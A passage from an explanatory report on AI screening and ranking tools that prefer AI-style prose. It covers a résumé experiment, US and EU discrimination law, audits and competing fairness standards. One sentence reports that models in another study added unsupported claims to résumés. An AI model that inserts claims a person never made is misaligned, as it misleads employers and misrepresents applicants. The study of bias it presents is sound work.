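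The researchers tested the scheme on 520 real résumés from project managers and designers. They randomly gave half the applicants GPT-4o, which the employer also used, and gave the other half a weaker model or none. The table shows the percentage of qualified applicants who passed, and the gap between the two halves in percentage points.

| Weaker group's model | Job | Qualified applicants who passed: one ticket | Two tickets | Gap: one ticket | Two tickets |
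|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Project manager | 11 | 14 | 10 | 5 |
| None | Designer | 22 | 38 | 27 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | Project manager | 9 | 11 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Designer | 26 | 30 | 15 | 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Project manager | 12 | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Designer | 33 | 36 | 0 | −1 |

The scheme helped most when the weaker group had no model. Among qualified designers, the figures imply pass rates of about 36% with GPT-4o and 9% without a model under one ticket, and about 38% for both groups under two. In every test, most qualified applicants still failed because the employer set the cutoff to keep out unqualified ones.

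The scoring software measured how closely a résumé's words matched the job description and wasn't a language model, so the result shows that a second ticket can reduce the effect of unequal access to writing tools, but not how well it would work against AI–AI bias. The researchers told the models not to add facts and found no invented facts in the résumés they checked, though they didn't check them all. If an employer's own model added unsupported claims, as Pappalardo's models did, the employer might hire someone for experience they never claimed.

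### When a style penalty is illegal

Discrimination law in the United States and the EU protects listed traits such as race, sex, religion and disability. Writing style isn't one of them, and people who write in the same style don't necessarily share a protected trait. An employer who rejects applicants for writing plainly may be making a mistake, but usually isn't breaking discrimination law.

A style penalty can be indirect discrimination, which US law calls "disparate impact", if it falls much more heavily on a protected group, for example one with less access to good models. Suppose a screening model invites 50% of applicants with AI-style text and 10% of the rest. If 60% of one ethnic group and 50% of another use AI, the model invites 34% of the first group and 30% of the second. The ratio is 0.88, which passes the US "four-fifths rule", a rough test that flags ratios below 0.8. If only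 30% of the second group use AI, the model invites 22% of them and the ratio is 0.65, which fails. The model penalizes unaided writing equally in both examples.

Even if the ratio is low, a US employer can defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant may still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt. An employer could probably defend requiring polished English of a copywriter much more easily than of a chef. Even for the copywriter, it would have to explain why it preferred AI-style prose to equally polished human prose.

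*PopResume* (2026) divides the effect of a protected trait on a résumé's score into two parts. One part comes through education and work experience, and an employer may be able to justify it. The other comes through stand-ins for the trait, such as names and addresses. Writing style could belong in either part, depending on the job.

### US rules in late 2026

Disparate-impact claims remain available under federal and state law, according to Littler's *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*, but federal support for them is weakening. In July 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job-discrimination law, proposed to stop requiring employers to report the demographic make-up of their workforces. The law firm Seyfarth points out that the EEOC's two-to-one vote only began the process.

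The EEOC also plans to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule and explain how an employer can prove that a test is job-related. The National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. *EEOC Advances Employer-Friendly Regulatory Agenda Under New Majority*, in Today's General Counsel, reports that the agency also plans to rescind its 1980 guidelines on national origin, which matter for people whose English reflects where they come from. These changes would not repeal the statute that allows disparate-impact claims, but employers would have less official guidance on what counts as proof.

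Some states are moving the other way. New York has written disparate-impact claims into its human rights law, as Paul Weiss' *New York State and City Employment Law Update* (2026) explains. Illinois has required employers to give notice of AI use since January 2026 and prohibits them from using AI in ways that discriminate, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026).

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires an independent "bias audit" of automated hiring tools. The auditor compares selection rates by race and gender, and the employer publishes the results. Gaebler and colleagues note that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and that it doesn't require them to do anything about a disparity. Researchers found only 19 published audits from the law's first six months.

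In December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports. The city has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Better enforcement wouldn't necessarily reveal a preference for AI-style text, since the audits compare results by race and gender, not by writing style.

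### The EU AI Act's delayed duties

The AI Act classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. An example in the European Commission's *Employment* guidance is a tool that scores applicants' answers on "linguistic and substantive criteria", so a machine evaluator that rewards prose style would also be high-risk. A tool that helps candidates tailor their own CVs is not in this class. Adding a person to approve the results doesn't by itself change a system's class under the Commission's draft guidelines, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*.

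Employers that use high-risk systems will have to monitor them, keep their automatic logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using a screening tool released before December 2027 for years without having these duties. The right to an explanation also depends on the high-risk classification, so it should have little practical effect on hiring before December 2027.

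The Omnibus also extends to employers a limited permission to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when they need it to detect bias. That could help them check whether a style penalty falls mainly on one ethnic group. But the duties set no limit on a stylistic preference that affects all groups equally.

### Correspondence tests as audits

Selection rates alone can't show whether a disparity comes from the evaluator or from real differences between applicants. Gaebler and colleagues had this problem with 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. GPT-3.5 gave its top score to Black and Hispanic applicants more often than to white ones, but white applicants passed more often when the researchers counted the top two scores as a pass. The estimates were imprecise, and the groups may have differed in qualifications.

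Researchers made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two genders, by changing the names, pronouns and other direct clues. Eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, generally rated the female and minority versions moderately higher. Qualifications couldn't explain this, because the versions were otherwise the same.

A regulator could run such a test before an employer starts using a tool. The test doesn't require access to the model's inner workings, demographic records of real applicants or data on later job performance. It can also be large, and *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) describes an audit with four pairs of invented candidates for each of 6,007 real job postings.

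The regulator could test for a preference for AI-style text by varying the prose instead of the candidate's name. Several people and several models would describe each candidate, and the regulator could limit how much the score may change between descriptions. It could separately check that the tool still scores better-qualified candidates higher.

A test based on names can miss discrimination, as the dialect experiments showed. Gaebler and colleagues also found that removing names and pronouns barely changed the disparities among real applicants, and that models could often infer race and gender from what was left. Results also vary between tasks, so a tool that is fair to teachers may be unfair to accountants.

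### Where the standards disagree

Suppose a machine evaluator tends to favor AI-style text over equally good alternatives. The table shows how the four limits on its choices would apply to the three running cases, and what a common rewrite would do.

| Standard | Writing prize | Résumé summary | Kettle listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with blind human judges | Allowed if the readers lean the same way | Allowed if recruiters lean the same way | Forbidden if shoppers choose as the research assistants did |
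| Equal selection | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Stability | Unsuitable, because the wording is what the judge assesses | Forbidden, except perhaps for writing jobs | Forbidden |
| Proof of prediction | Unsuitable, because there is nothing further to predict | Allowed as far as the data support it | Allowed only if AI-style listings go with better kettles |
| Common rewrite | Destroys the entry | Removes much of the advantage, but also a sample of the applicant's writing | Works well if the facts stay the same |

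The other standards would allow the preference for AI-style text in all three cases if the organiser gave the right instruction, used a panel that shared the preference, told people about the AI, or let them ask for a human review.

For the kettle, the limits on choices mostly agree, and the remedy is fairly easy: a shopping assistant could turn each listing into a table of facts in the same format before comparing them. For the prize, equal selection depends on someone's judgment of which stories are equally good, so it is close to requiring agreement with human judges. The organisers would do best to choose readers whose taste they are willing to defend.

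The proposed standards differ most on the résumé summary. An evaluator that gives AI-style text 7 extra points could keep all 7 under a disclosure rule. A rule requiring agreement with human readers would allow 5 if recruiters reading blind gave that many. A rule requiring proof of prediction would allow 0.8, and an equal-selection rule would allow none. The last two rules conflict even when the employer knows the group averages exactly, because using an average as evidence means treating some equally good applicants differently. An employer can reduce the conflict by giving everyone a work test and relying less on style.

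The law also treats these cases differently. The AI Act's high-risk category covers the résumé case but not the kettle case, and usually not the prize case. It also covers grading that counts towards a student's final evaluation, according to the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* guidance. A platform that ranks self-employed workers for consumers is high-risk too, so a plumber whose profile is ranked below a more polished one may have rights that a kettle seller doesn't.
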